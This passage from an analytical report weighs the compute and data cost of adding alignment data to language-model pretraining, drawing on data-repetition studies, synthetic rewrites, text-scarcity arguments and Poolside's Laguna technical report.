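| 1.1 billion parameters | 29 | 89 | 496 | 19% |

The share falls for the larger model because the generator stays the same size while each pretraining step takes more compute. Generation should therefore be a smaller share of the total for a frontier model, provided the alignment data doesn't grow much faster than the rest of the corpus.

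### Whether compute or text runs out first

If a developer's compute is fixed, adding alignment data displaces other training tokens. These may be fresh text, another pass over old text or synthetic rewrites, which differ greatly in value.

In the standard early work on repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repeated passes over the same text bring diminishing gains, typically after about four. More recently, Yu and Xiong trained models on a small collection of web text until another pass no longer lowered the loss on a separate reference set. They then estimated how much fresh text, used only once, would have given the same average score on nine benchmarks.

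| Model size | Unique tokens | Total training tokens | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 billion | 5.5 billion | 2.9 billion | 0.49 |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 10.9 billion | 6.6 billion | 0.57 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 17.5 billion | 7.9 billion | 0.41 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 39.3 billion | 15.5 billion | 0.36 |
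| 2 billion | 4 billion | 52.4 billion | 21.8 billion | 0.37 |

The last column is the ratio of the two totals after subtracting the unique tokens from each. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, 37.1 billion repeated tokens had the same effect as 13.3 billion fresh ones.

These averages cover 13 to 18 passes. The early repeats helped more than average, and the last ones added almost nothing, because training stopped when more repeats no longer helped. So if alignment data displaces only those last passes, the replacement and addition taxes are almost the same.

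However, a developer short of text can do better by rewriting it than by repeating it many times. With SynPro's rewrites of the same 2.2 billion tokens, the 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 56.8 billion tokens and scored as well as it would have with about 57 billion fresh ones. Alignment data that displaces such rewrites could reduce capability nearly as much as alignment data that displaces new web pages.

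That may overstate the value of the rewrites, because many of them are questions and answers, a format that resembles several of the benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which tests how well a model continues ordinary passages, the SynPro model scored 49.2%, compared with 52.6% for a model trained on the same amount of fresh text.

Some of the literature on scarce text also comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. Yu and Xiong claim that good text can't keep pace with demand, citing among other works *BeyondWeb*, a 2025 report by DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Niklaus and colleagues tested two rewriting methods from that report. Models trained on the rewritten text scored 13.7 and 13.0 on average, no better than the 13.8 of a model trained on the web corpus DCLM.

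Minder and colleagues argue that the compute overhead of alignment data is acceptable because text is becoming scarce relative to compute. They cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If developers divide the extra compute evenly between larger models and more tokens, the number of training tokens doubles each year. After three years, they would use each web page about seven times as often as before. Little fresh text would then remain, so compute spent on writing and adding reflections would take little away from learning it.

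The argument is good support for adding short reflections to existing documents, which removes no text. It is weaker support for replacing documents, because scarcity makes unique pages more valuable while making repeated ones less valuable. Each run also has limited compute, which the developer could use for a larger model or better rewrites.

### What developers report about their budgets

Recent technical reports suggest that developers differ in how close they are to running out of text. The Olmo 3 mixture was a third smaller than the pool it came from, so some cleaned text went unused. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models, each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones.

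Those totals imply an average of 1.1 passes, but the repetition was uneven. Poolside chose the mixture for Laguna M.1, the larger model, by hand and later found that it had repeated the most valuable subsets too much. For XS.2, it kept more of the web text it had filtered out before and used synthetic rewrites to reduce the repetition. Synthetic data made up about 13% of the XS.2 mixture. Alignment data could have replaced repeated text in M.1 with little loss, but in XS.2 it would have had to compete with those rewrites.

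At this scale, 1% of the training data is 300 billion tokens. M.1 uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 185 times as much compute as one of Tice and colleagues' models. At the same price and efficiency, its pretraining would cost about $6.5 million, and 1% more training would add $65,000. Writing 300 billion tokens would cost about $16,000 at the FinePhrase rate and $460,000 at the REWIRE rate. It would cost much less if a few billion tokens were enough, but experiments at 500 billion tokens can't show whether a model needs a fixed number of alignment tokens or a fixed share of the training data.

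Developers already tolerate inefficiencies larger than 1%. About 5% of M.1's training tokens were padding, even though Poolside packed several documents into each window.

For XS.2, Poolside replaced the handmade mixture with one chosen by a system called AutoMixer. In each round, the system trained about 60 small models, each on 60 billion tokens of a different mixture, and learned to predict benchmark scores from the mixture's proportions. It then searched for proportions that would raise the scores without moving too far from the original mixture. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, the new mixture raised the GSM8K score by 41% and lowered the score on the harder version of ARC by 6.8%, both in relative terms.

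The final XS.2 mixture was 30.6% raw code, 25.2% web text, 25.4% synthetic data and text about code, 9.0% mathematics and 9.8% everything else. AutoMixer's targets were coding, mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge, and did not include alignment. A search like this would give alignment data a larger share only if that data raised scores on one of those targets. A developer who wanted more alignment data would have to reserve a share in advance or add an alignment test to the targets.
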